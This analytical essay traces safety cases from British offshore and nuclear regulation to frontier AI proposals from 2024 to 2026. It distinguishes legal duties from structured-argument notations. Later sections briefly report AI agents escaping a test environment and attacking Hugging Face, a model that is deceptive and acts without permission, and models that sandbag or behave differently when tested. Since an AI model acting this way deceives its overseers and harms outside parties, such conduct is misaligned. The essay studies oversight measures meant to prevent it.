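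Leveson's criticism applies first to the argument and the task of producing it, whatever the notation, though an impressive diagram could make the problem worse by making its author more confident. It also applies to a regime if the law requires operators to demonstrate safety and nobody searches hard for contrary evidence. A regulator can do some of this searching, but Rushby worries that a custom-made safety case may have few reviewers apart from its developers and the regulator, and that even diligent reviewers may not overcome the bias.

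His remedy is to look systematically for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step in the argument might fail. For example, a reviewer of a claim about a gas detector might ask whether salt could block it. The current GSN standard lets an author draw such a challenge in the diagram, but someone still has to think of it.

Wilkinson writes that some well-managed installations had poor safety cases, while some poor installations had safety cases that made conditions look better than they were. Researchers therefore can't use the quality of a safety case as a measure of safety without checking the installation.

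### Whether the offshore record supports GSN

The 13 safety cases behind HSE's 70% estimate date from 1995 or earlier. Kelly's thesis, which defined GSN, followed in 1998, and his later list of early GSN projects did not include an oil platform. Early versions of GSN existed by 1995, but there is no sign that the operators behind these safety cases used them. Neither HSE's estimate nor a fall in accidents in the first years after Cullen's report is therefore evidence for GSN.

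The fall in leaks after 2004 is harder to interpret, because some operators could have adopted GSN by then. Without knowing which operators used it, researchers cannot tell whether GSN contributed to the fall, had no effect or hindered it.

A supporter of structured arguments could reply that the record supports the more basic duty to justify safety. In both traditions, the people who create a risk are expected to explain why they think it is under control, and GSN is one way to make that explanation clearer.

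Some evidence supports this reply. Wilkinson thinks the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it, not from the finished document. In one of his examples, people preparing the safety case for a 1970s platform realised that long sections of its pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves. A failure there would have had major consequences, and the operator spent about £6 million on modifications. A manager in HSE's survey similarly said the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles".

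But these companies were preparing their explanations for a regulator that could refuse them. HSE thought companies had a strong incentive to do thorough work because they knew it would probe their safety cases, and that this indirect effect might be at least as great as the direct effect of its assessments. Wilkinson also considers a competent, independent regulator essential. The offshore record therefore gives its best support to a duty to justify safety to someone who can refuse the justification. An engineer who draws a GSN argument for colleagues has to explain the reasoning, but not to someone with that power.

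Different data would be needed to separate the possible causes of an improvement in safety:

| Possible cause | A comparison that would help to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Inspection | Leak rates on similar installations that all have accepted safety cases but receive different numbers of inspections |
| Engineering changes | Leak rates before and after each installation fitted new equipment, set against the dates when its safety case was written and accepted |
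| A new regulator | Accident rates before April 1991, when HSE took over offshore safety, and between then and May 1993, when most of the Safety Case Regulations came into force |
| The duty to justify safety | Installations whose companies required safety cases although local law did not, compared with similar installations without them |
| A structured argument | Installations under the same regulator, some with structured arguments and others with narratives |
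| A diagram | Reviewers looking for the same faults in the same structured argument, presented either as text or in GSN |

The comparison of regulators would be imperfect because companies were already preparing for the new rules before May 1993. Researchers would also have to rely mainly on records of leaks and injuries, because disasters like Piper Alpha are too rare to reveal a trend.

In the survey for HSE's 1995 evaluation, three large oil companies said they applied a safety case approach worldwide, and the evaluation notes that companies were using some of the lessons abroad even where local law did not require it. Those foreign installations had some form of safety case without Britain's regulator, so they may have made it possible to study the duty by itself. Companies that adopt safety cases voluntarily may already be unusually careful, so it would be best to compare each foreign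 installation's record before and after its company introduced them.

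## 2024 to 2026: how frontier AI writing tells the history

By early 2024, several researchers had called on AI developers to provide evidence that their systems were safe, but were vague about what it should contain. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers write safety cases. They criticized one proposal for evidence "informed by evaluations of dangerous capabilities and controllability" and a California bill's "positive safety determination" because, in their view, neither made clear how test results would justify the conclusion that a system was safe.

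Other writers soon made similar proposals. They had to explain to AI researchers what a safety case was and where it came from, often in a paragraph or less, and in so little space it is easy to conflate the two traditions. The mildest form of this is to mention regulated industries and structured arguments together without explaining the difference. A writer can also mislabel one as the other, for instance by describing a legal duty as if it had always required a structured argument. The most serious mistake is to credit one with the other's results, for example by citing a fall in offshore deaths as evidence for GSN.

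### How the defence definition reached AI

Irving (2024) quoted the Ministry of Defence's definition in full in *Safety cases at AISI*, a post for the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), which tests frontier AI models. He named Defence Standard 00-56 as the source but did not mention that the ministry wrote the standard for its own contracts. The definition suited his purpose because it leaves the content of the argument open. Developers were taking different approaches to safety, and each could build a case for its own system and the way people would use it.

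Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) cite the same standard in *Safety cases for frontier AI* but reword its definition. They too describe a safety case as a structured argument backed by evidence, but it has to show that the system is "safe enough" in its "operational context". Their definition drops the ministry's requirement that the case be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The paper later restores some of that meaning by requiring reviewers to check that the argument is valid and that the evidence supports it. Of the three qualities dropped from the definition, comprehensibility was the one York's researchers had most often found missing in industrial safety cases.

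The phrase "operational context" replaces the ministry's "given application in a given environment". This is a larger change than it looks, because a frontier AI model, unlike a missile launcher sold to the ministry, has no single application. Buhl and colleagues explain that its context will often be widespread deployment, in which many people use it for whatever they like. They acknowledge that nobody can assess every way such a system might cause harm, and suggest that developers of more capable systems may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead.

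Clymer and colleagues wrote their own definition of a safety case: a "structured rationale" that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. For AI, they narrowed the harm to catastrophes, events on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer must show that the probability of the system causing one during a set period of use is below a threshold, such as 0.1%.

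By January 2025 the definitions had begun to merge. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes the AI safety case as "a new version of safety cases", so readers can at least tell that something has changed. Its definition combines a probability threshold like Clymer's with the ministry's reference to application and environment. The sources it cites for this include the defence standard, Clymer and colleagues, Irving, and Buhl and colleagues. Irving and Buhl's team had both taken their definitions from the standard, so there is less independent agreement among these sources than there appears to be.

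Two international documents appear to continue the chain: the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by AI scientists, and the International AI Safety Report 2026, which experts wrote for governments. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), both base their definitions of a safety case on Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues. If so, a definition that the ministry devised for its own purchases has reached documents intended for governments around the world, partly through a paper from a research centre. The source of the definitions does not show how either document treats the history of safety case regimes.

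### One history for two inventions

Clymer and colleagues offer almost no history. They introduce the safety case as "a method of presenting safety evidence used in six industries in the UK", citing Sujan's comparison of those industries. This describes the documents fairly but omits that many companies write them because a law or a customer requires it. A newcomer might suppose that companies in six industries had each chosen the same way of reporting their results.

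Buhl and colleagues give a fuller history. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to show that a product was safe by following specific design rules. Accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led people to question this approach, because the rules did not encourage developers to assess their systems comprehensively. Safety cases emerged as the alternative, then spread to defence, aerospace, computer security, software and self-driving vehicles.

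This is roughly right as a history of regimes. The Robens committee, Flixborough and Piper Alpha all fall within those decades, although the Windscale fire came earlier. But Buhl and colleagues have just defined a safety case as an argument about outcomes, which they call its "defining feature", and "not just a collection of decision-relevant information". The offshore regulations that followed Piper Alpha defined it as a document containing listed particulars. The paper therefore gives the history of the legal document rather than of the structured argument it defines.

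This mislabelling will probably lead readers to conclude that the lesson lawmakers drew from industrial disasters was the need for explicit argument. Buhl and colleagues leave out the computers in the nuclear shutdown system, which gave engineers their reason to write structured arguments, and the narrative safety cases that York's researchers found so hard to follow. They also describe defence as adopting safety cases from other industries, although the definition they use came from defence. The mistake is understandable, since they rely on a later work by Kelly, who in 2003 had already described the aftermath of Piper Alpha as a demand for "an adequate argument of safety".

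*Safety Cases Explained: How to Argue an AI is Safe*, a forum post based largely on Buhl and colleagues' paper, mislabels a different regime, aircraft certification. It discusses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so it dates from 2025 or later. The post compares two kinds of evidence that readers might want before boarding a new Boeing airplane: a report of 100 test flights with no crashes and a few minor problems that the pilots handled, and a systematic analysis of every known way the airplane could fail, with evidence that each failure will not happen or that safeguards will contain it. It suggests that most people would prefer the analysis and says that "this is actually how airplane safety works". Governments require stress tests, simulations of extreme weather and test flights, and nobody can sell the airplane until they approve it. The post calls the result a safety case.

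Governments do approve airplanes, but their approval does not depend on the kind of argument the post teaches. The example is meant to persuade readers that explicit argument makes airplanes safe, yet airliner software achieved its good record under guidelines that contain no such argument. Buhl and colleagues also name aviation as an industry in which safety cases are common, which is easier to defend for air traffic control than for onboard software.

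Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) are more careful in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, a paper for a conference that AISI organised. Bloomfield had helped to develop Adelard's methods, and he and Rushby write that they were "among the first to propose structured safety cases", which allows for older, unstructured ones. They also present the assurance case as a generalisation of an earlier idea, instead of reading the modern meaning back into the past. But one of their sentences is muddled and can be read as saying that a public inquiry into nuclear safety created HSE. HSE came out of the general reform of safety law in the 1970s, and they probably mean that the inquiry led HSE to publish its thinking about tolerable risk.

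Feakins, Habli and Morgan say that Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. The licensing Act dates from that year, more than a decade before the structured arguments they discuss alongside it.

### GSN and "UK standards"

Clymer and colleagues say they summarise safety cases in GSN "following UK standards". They cite the 2021 GSN standard, which volunteers wrote and no law requires anyone to follow.

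The phrase used by Clymer and colleagues is true if it means only that people in Britain published a standard for GSN. But someone who has just read that six British industries use safety cases will probably take it to mean that the country's safety rules call for GSN diagrams. The phrase makes a voluntary notation sound official, which is the opposite of the mislabelling in the history by Buhl and colleagues, where a legal document is described as a structured argument.

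GSN contributes fairly little to what Clymer and colleagues propose. Their method is modelled on failure modes and effects analysis, an older technique in which engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and work out the consequences. It has six steps:

1. Define the whole system that the developer wants to deploy, including its AI models, other software and human staff, and the setting in which it will operate.
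2. Replace the general claim that it will not cause a catastrophe with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the system helping someone develop a weapon of mass destruction.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for instance that outsiders cannot steal the model.
4. Divide the whole into smaller subsystems, such as one AI agent and the software that monitors it.
5. Show that each subsystem is unlikely to cause any of those outcomes by itself.
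6. Show that the subsystems are also unlikely to cause them by interacting.

The developer may assign a probability to each claim and combine them. In an invented example, a developer estimates a 0.03% chance of one catastrophe, 0.04% of another and 0.05% of a third. Each is below the example threshold of 0.1%, but if no two can happen together, the total is 0.12% and the system fails. An engineer could calculate this total from a GSN diagram, a spreadsheet or a paragraph of prose.

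The claims about each subsystem can rest on four types of argument, which Clymer and colleagues illustrate with reasons to believe that a robber will not steal a diamond. The first is that the AI system lacks dangerous abilities, as an infant is unable to steal anything. The second is that outside controls restrain it, as jail restrains a robber. The third is that it reliably behaves well, as an honest person does. The fourth is that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe, as the head of the security company might say that the diamond is secure. These categories describe the reasons for believing a claim, and none of them depends on a British precedent.

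Writers after Clymer were more tentative about notation. Irving mentioned GSN and CAE as established methods but was unsure how much structure was appropriate, because most of the important details would depend on scientific debate about experiments. Buhl and colleagues used "argument" in GSN's sense and noted that CAE uses the word differently. In February 2025 AISI published *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025). The accompanying post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, listed the choice of notation among the questions the researchers could not yet answer.

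Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a particular method, Assurance 2.0, which extends CAE. It limits authors to five kinds of step, so that they can't invent a new form of reasoning whenever the argument gets difficult. The lower claims in a step should together guarantee the claim above them. For example, if an author divides a claim about a system into claims about its parts, a separate claim has to establish that no part is missing. Reviewers can attach a doubt to any point in the argument, and the author must answer it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby justify these rules by their experience with critical systems and their worries about complacency and confirmation bias, not by any official standard.

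AISI's own work has mostly concerned the content of arguments. It lists five publications on safety cases between December 2024 and June 2025, and four have titles that describe a template, a sketch or an example. The first was a template for arguing that a system lacks dangerous cyberattack abilities. AISI called it a proof of concept and said a full safety case might also argue that the developer has an appropriate safety culture and properly trained staff. The offshore regulations of 1992 had made the company's management of safety a central part of the safety case. AISI's researchers began with the technical argument and left management for later, much as engineers of computer systems had done.

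### What AI writers claim for the record

The frontier AI texts make few claims about the results of safety cases, and several report criticism. Clymer and colleagues cite Leveson for the problem that a safety case may omit an important danger without its evaluators noticing, and the Nimrod review for a similar concern. Their remedy, adapted from Haddon-Cave, is for independent experts to write a "risk case" explaining how the system could cause harm, with at least as much expert effort as went into the safety case. The evaluator would hear both sides before deciding, as if the AI system were on trial.

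Buhl and colleagues concede that "there is little empirical evidence for the efficacy of safety cases", citing Habli and colleagues at York. They add that such evidence is hard to produce, that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, and that people in Britain recognise them as best practice. The last two points are weak support, since a method can be well regarded and widely adopted without producing results. The concession is still prominent and fair, but it does not separate the evidence about regimes from the evidence about arguments.

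AISI's 2025 post places the mandatory and voluntary traditions side by side and describes safety cases simply as "a widely used technique". Wide use would be some evidence of value if companies had freely chosen the technique. Offshore operators had to write safety cases whether or not they thought them useful, so the number of operators writing them is not evidence that the documents help. The description is accurate enough for companies that write safety cases voluntarily, as some developers of self-driving vehicles do.

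Bloomfield and Rushby come closest to claiming results, because they cite an accident record. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. In the first seven, engineers describe the system's surroundings, state what it has to do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, check that the requirements deal with the hazards, design the system, and build it, verifying that it meets the requirements. The eighth is an assurance case explaining why this work is sufficient.

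They write that accidents in modern aircraft have come from requirements that did not deal with all the hazards, and none from a failure to verify the system against its requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after software pushed its nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The engineers had not properly dealt with the danger of a fault in that one sensor.

Bloomfield and Rushby credit the good record to verification methods they call elementary, slow and expensive, such as code review and testing, and not to the assurance case. Someone skimming the paper could miss this, because it lists the assurance case with those methods as a normal part of building a flight control system, even though the software guidelines have never required an explicit argument. Such a reader might credit the assurance case, the eighth step in the list, with the success of verification,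 the seventh. Bloomfield and Rushby place the traditions side by side but do not make that mistake themselves.

### Who would be able to refuse

Buhl and colleagues separate the two traditions most clearly when they discuss what safety cases are for. They consider a company that writes safety cases for its own use. One team prepares the case, an internal review team evaluates it, and senior managers decide whether to deploy the system. Buhl and colleagues expect explicit reasoning to help reviewers find gaps, show which conclusions depend on a safeguard that has stopped working, and let people who disagree identify the exact claim in dispute.

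The next part covers several ways a government might use safety cases. A regulator could require developers to submit them for information only, with no power to block a release. It could use them to check whether developers have met a legal duty to manage risk. Courts or regulators could also use them after an accident to decide whether a developer had been negligent. For the second use, Buhl and colleagues point to nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways, where they say a regulator must approve a safety case before licensing a facility. They correctly attribute the power to permit operation to the law and the regulator, but they simplify British law, since ONR does not formally accept every nuclear safety case and HSE's acceptance of an offshore safety case is itself the permission to operate.

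Their reasons for preferring safety cases to fixed rules are likewise about regulation. Rules for frontier AI would be hard to write and would soon be out of date. Developers know more about their systems than officials do, and there are few enough developers for a regulator to examine each case closely. These are reasons for goal-setting regulation, and they would apply equally if every safety case were written in ordinary prose. The paper's recommendations are relatively modest. It says governments should encourage companies to write and share safety cases and "consider" using them to assess compliance with potential future regulation.

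Clymer and colleagues assume stronger powers but say less about their legal basis. Independent auditors would monitor each system after its release, and the system would lose its certification if new evidence undermined the safety case. A developer would need a new assessment to keep the system in use beyond the agreed period. The evaluator might be a regulator or an industry committee, and the difference matters because a developer can usually leave a voluntary scheme more easily than a regulator's jurisdiction. The proposal doesn't specify a law to create the certification or a penalty for operating without it.

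They recommend published guidelines like ONR's, public expert meetings like those of the US Food and Drug Administration, and a risk table from international aviation. They also want regulators to turn their guidelines into "hard standards" as far as possible, such as a required level of accuracy for aircraft navigation. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators replace safety cases with precise rules for each level of capability once they understand it. The British reformers had moved the other way, from fixed rules towards goals. In both AI papers, safety cases are partly a way to regulate systems that nobody yet knows how to write rules for.

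A regime also determines who sets the standard of safety. Buhl and colleagues mention ALARP as one approach other industries use. Their example of an objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. Clymer and colleagues' example was 0.1% over the deployment period. If that period were a year, their threshold would be 10,000 times higher. Both figures are only illustrations, and the two papers define the harm differently, but the gap gives some idea of how much would depend on who chose the number. Buhl and colleagues write that regulators typically set such objectives where a law applies, and that reviewers should question the objectives a developer sets for itself.

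AISI's researchers proposed no legal powers in either post. Irving noted that two developers had already mentioned safety cases in their own plans, Anthropic under the name "affirmative cases". In the 2025 post, a writer sends the safety case to a red team, which attacks it, and then to a decision-maker, and either can send it back. The researchers thought safety cases were probably most useful, for now, in decisions within companies. In one of their examples, a team consults an existing safety case after someone shares a way around the model's safeguards on social media. All of these people might work for the developer, which could then overrule the red team or the decision-maker, or change the procedure.

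*Safety Cases Explained* mislabels aircraft certification but recognizes that AI safety cases lack the "institutional teeth" of those in aviation. It notes that Google DeepMind had promised to release certain dangerous models only after an internal body had reviewed an adequate safety case, and that Anthropic had made a similar promise. Both companies had also produced early examples. But the post warns that the commitments were vague and that companies could ignore them at any time.

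The post also describes a European code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers to justify in detail why their models' remaining risks are acceptable but does not require a structured, comprehensive argument. The British offshore regulations similarly required a demonstration and left the reasoning to the operator. The rules closest to a safety case regime for AI may therefore not use the form of argument AI researchers have been developing.

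### The texts compared

The table puts these findings together. The last column gives the most serious way in which each text joins the two traditions.

| Text | Definition and its source | History told | Record claimed | Form of case proposed | Legal powers proposed | How it joins the traditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, March 2024 | A structured rationale that harm is unlikely; their own wording | Six British industries use the method | None; reports criticism | Six-step risk analysis, summarised in GSN | Certification that can be revoked, with no law specified | Mislabels GSN as following "UK standards" |
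| Irving, 2024 | Defence Standard 00-56, quoted in full | None | None | Sketches of arguments, with GSN and CAE as options | None | Uses only the argument tradition |
| Buhl and colleagues, October 2024 | Defence Standard 00-56, reworded | A response to accidents of the 1960s to 1980s | Little empirical evidence, but practitioners approve | Scope, objectives, arguments and evidence | Options including reporting, checks on compliance and liability | Mislabels the legal document as a structured argument, but separates the two when discussing regulation |
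| Bloomfield and Rushby, December 2024 | An assurance case justifying the main safety claim; their own wording | Structured cases developed from an earlier idea | Good aircraft record, credited to verification | Assurance 2.0, based on CAE | Outside evaluators could approve deployment, with no law specified | Side by side |
| AISI's post on Hilton and colleagues' paper, 2025 | A precise claim, evidence and an argument linking them | A "widely used technique" | Wide use only | An argument in a notation still to be chosen | None; mainly for decisions within companies | Side by side |
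| *Safety Cases Explained*, 2025 or later | Taken largely from Buhl and colleagues | Aircraft certification as the model | Aviation as an example of success, without figures | A tree of claims and evidence | Discusses government mandates and licences | Mislabels aircraft certification as a safety case |

### Piper Alpha and the missing claim

None of the passages in the table credits a notation with a fall in accidents, and none uses Piper Alpha or the offshore record to argue for structured arguments, so the most serious of the three mistakes does not appear in them. Six texts are too few to show how common any of the mistakes is in AI writing generally.

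Piper Alpha does appear in recent writing about safety cases for other systems. Hawkins wrongly describes the duty that followed the disaster as one to "explicitly argue" for safety, but when he discusses GSN he does not claim that the notation reduced accidents. In slides on the history of British safety law, NCC Group (2026), a security consultancy, traces the "original concept" of the safety case to Cullen's report. The slides accurately describe the resulting law as a duty to demonstrate that the operator has identified major hazards and reduced the risks to ALARP. But they date the concept too late, because nuclear licensees and chemical companies were justifying their safety in writing before 1988.

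A reader who combines three of the sources may well conclude that GSN diagrams made the North Sea safer, though none of the three makes that claim. One explains that safety cases were a response to industrial disasters, and another reports that offshore accidents fell by more than 75% after the reforms. The third defines a safety case as a structured argument and illustrates it with a GSN diagram.

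## 2026: whether the precedent carries over to AI

AI writers often cite the older industries as a reason to adopt safety cases without explaining how the reasoning works. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, reconstruct it from the papers by Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues. Their version has four parts:

- Fact: safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
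- Premise: those industries offer techniques that can transfer to frontier AI.
- Conclusion: AI developers should use safety cases.
- Condition: the developers must actually adopt some of the relevant techniques, or the premise gives no support to the conclusion.

Feakins and colleagues accept the conclusion but complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name and basic idea of a safety case and left out much of the method, so the condition is in doubt.

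### Justifying the whole life of a system

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise AI safety cases for justifying a finished system just before deployment and neglecting the rest of its life. They compare this with aerospace, where engineers make an engine safe through decisions taken throughout its development. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one step among many. An AI developer who builds a model, tests it for dangerous behaviour and finds none has only the last part of such a case. Feakins and colleagues think no other safety-critical industry would accept that.

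Their example of a fuller approach starts with a model that has learned about chemical and biological weapons from its training data. The data is too extensive for the developer to remove everything dangerous, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because that method is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone responsible for the remaining risk must then accept it or spend more on reducing it. The safety case records each decision, and their GSN diagram divides the controls on each hazard into development, deployment and post-deployment.

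The criticism is partly one of emphasis. Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment but wrote that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system. The emphasis still matters if a model can detect a test and behave differently, because good results just before release then prove little. Records of what the training rewarded would give a reviewer a second kind of evidence.

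British nuclear licences and the defence standard both require a safety case to cover a system's whole life, and the regimes also have a regulator who can intervene early. An AI developer who followed the advice of Feakins and colleagues would write the argument earlier, but no one outside the company would gain the power to act on it.

Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn guidance into precise rules, or "hard standards", where possible. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases belong to flexible, goal-setting regulation. This objection is less convincing, because goal-setting regimes contain many fixed rules, as the offshore regulations do. Feakins and colleagues themselves suggest that AI might benefit from something like the car industry's safety integrity levels, which are graded requirements set by a published standard.

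### Problems in the reconstruction

Feakins and colleagues also join the two traditions. They set the 1965 date for nuclear safety cases beside GSN and the Ministry of Defence's much later definition. They mention the offshore law only under future research, as an example of "governance infrastructure" alongside a car industry standard, and they cite the 1992 regulations, which ministers have since replaced twice. This placement makes the law look like something that might eventually support AI safety cases, although it legally required North Sea operators to write theirs.

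They also write that Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues rely on the fact that other industries have used safety cases "successfully". Neither passage they quote contains a claim of success, and the "fact" in their own reconstruction is only that industries have used safety cases. Buhl and colleagues even concede that the evidence is weak, citing a paper that Habli co-wrote.

Adding the word is understandable, since it would be odd to borrow a technique without believing that it works. But the success then needs its own evidence. The condition doesn't provide that evidence either, because AI developers could adopt every technique faithfully and find that some don't work on AI.

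In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, doubts that it is clear how to apply the community's methods to advanced AI, or whether they would work. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. A boundary drawn too narrowly leaves out risks they are responsible for, and one drawn too widely includes risks they cannot control. They then specify the conditions in which the system will operate, usually concentrating on its intended use.

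These steps are easier for a gas platform than for a general-purpose model that can use software tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an engineer had drawn the boundary around the test environment, the analysis would have left out Hugging Face.

The ALARP principle also transfers to AI less easily than Feakins and colleagues suggest. They note that a risk assessment combines the probability of harm with its severity, and that the severity of human extinction might seem infinite, which would make even a negligible probability intolerable. They think ALARP eases this problem, but it does so only if someone puts a finite value on the loss, because no precaution can be grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm.

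Even with a finite value, the calculation can require a developer to spend a great deal. Suppose a precaution would reduce the probability of an event that kills 8 billion people by one in a million, preventing 8,000 deaths on average. If an analyst valued preventing each death at £2 million, the precaution would be worth £16 billion, and ALARP would normally require the developer to take it if it cost that much. The result depends on a tiny change in probability that nobody now knows how to measure.

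### Three arguments from precedent

The reconstruction treats the precedent as one argument, but AI writers could be making at least three: one based on the notation, one on the regime and one on the duty to justify safety.

The argument from notation is that AI developers should use GSN or CAE because engineers in other fields do. This holds only if the notation helps people reviewing AI systems understand arguments better, or find more faults in them, than clear prose does. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases based on GSN. That shows how widely one customer's suppliers used GSN, but not whether it helped reviewers.

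They also give an example that offers the notation some support. In a CAE template for AI, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence is enough. CAE has a separate place for the argument, which makes the omission easier to see. But using CAE didn't prevent the omission, and a careful reader might have noticed it in prose too.

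The argument from the safety case regime is that governments should make AI developers justify their safety to a regulator who can refuse them, as Britain did with operators. This needs a law, a company to bear the duty, a decision point early enough for a refusal to prevent harm, and a regulator that can tell a good justification from a bad one. The companies are easy to find because few develop frontier models.

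Timing is harder to carry over. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so a regulator that could only block a model's public release could not have prevented it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares such a power to braking only when a car nears a cliff. The driver may know exactly where the edge is and still go over, because the brakes take longer than expected. He adds that a company can create danger without deploying anything, for instance if poor security lets others steal its research. In response, a nuclear-style regime could require permission to train a model, since nuclear hold-points apply well before a plant operates.

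The regulator's judgement may be the most serious difficulty. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Anthropic considered a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and might deliberately underperform in tests of its abilities. An assessor could not rely on a reassuring test result alone from such a model. In contrast, HSE's assessors could draw on engineering knowledge about fires, steel and escape routes.

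Westover expects that unclear standards and pressure to continue would lead auditors to approve dangerous models, giving companies "a stamp of approval". This objection is strong against a regime that has to accept some of the cases it receives, but weaker against one that actually puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a regulator there would have to refuse every case if none were convincing. Such a regime would amount to a moratorium on dangerous models, and its supporters would need to defend it as a moratorium.

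The argument from the duty is that people who create a serious risk should explain to someone who can reject the explanation why the risk is under control. This argument doesn't depend on a notation, and the offshore record supports it better than it supports the notations. For the argument to hold for AI, preparing the explanation must lead developers to find and correct problems. The people preparing one North Sea safety case could look at the pipework and see that valves were missing. AI developers can't inspect a model's intentions in this way, so preparing a safety case will probably be better at exposing weak security and missing monitors than at revealing what the model will do.

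### Whether a company can use safety cases alone

Advocates' best reply to these doubts is that a structured argument can help a company even if no law requires it. Clymer and colleagues wrote for companies as well as regulators, and Buhl and colleagues also expected internal reviewers to benefit. For example, a clear argument may help a research director decide whether to stop a training run.

This is a good reason for companies to try safety cases, but it does not depend on the British precedent, because a company can judge from its own experience whether the arguments help. It also does not show that the company will act on the arguments when doing so is expensive.

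In September 2026, OpenAI made the expensive decision to cancel the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that the company could refuse one of its own products. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. But the reported reasons were test results, and nothing in the account indicates that a safety case revealed the problem or led to the decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also suggested that the model would not have been good for users, which is a commercial reason as well as a safety one.

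David Robinson, a former employee who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, gives a less favourable account of the company. In an article covered by Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he wrote that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary. If he is right, adding a safety argument to the process may do little, because its reviewers would be under the same pressure to launch.

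According to Engadget, Robinson wanted AI companies to be modelled on nuclear plants and busy airports, with "layers of redundancy" and careful planning. The headline also turns this advice about how to run a company into a proposal for regulation.

### What OpenAI has adopted

OpenAI had begun tightening its internal rules before then. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company described the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards as models grew more capable, not simply a reaction to the attack.

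In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post published on 28 September, OpenAI proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI defines as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

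The definition comes from the argument tradition. The requirement to have the document before continuing resembles permissioning, except that the company would give itself permission. The reference to aviation repeats a mistake that earlier AI writers made about aircraft certification.

In outline, the guidelines would have developers check the training data and the programs that score the model's answers before a run, to make sure neither rewards cheating. Developers would also attack their own test environments to find weaknesses. During the run, monitors would look for dangerous actions and alert someone on call. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI wants developers to store records of the agents' activity so that nobody can alter them afterwards. After an incident, the developer would investigate the cause and publish an account.

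OpenAI recommended that several senior managers review the safety case for a training run, and that each be able to veto the run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, names the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. OpenAI said it was already putting these recommendations into practice.

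Vetoes within a company are useful, but they work only as long as the company respects them. An offshore manager can't abolish HSE's power to refuse a safety case, whereas OpenAI can change who holds a veto or stop using the procedure.

Mowshowitz praises the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on lists of risks, which can be incomplete. He would also count a model's attempt to cause harm as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. As he outlines them, the guidelines are largely measures to take and topics to cover. In that respect they are closer to the schedules of the 1992 offshore regulations than to a structured argument, which would also explain why the measures were enough.

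The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment inside or outside the company. This gap is the opposite of the one Feakins and colleagues found in earlier AI work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, goes further by covering research, internal deployment and external deployment, and by requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It lists safety cases among the processes OpenAI has introduced and acknowledges that its requirements slow releases.

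These reviews resemble the hold-points on a nuclear site, but different people make the decisions. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, "may" review the decisions and that a board committee oversees them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, issued in April 2025, the group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can approve or reject.

OpenAI also signed agreements in November with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms. Apollo Research, one of the four, will place six people in the company for four months to examine four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers:

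1. Training did not encourage such behaviour.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

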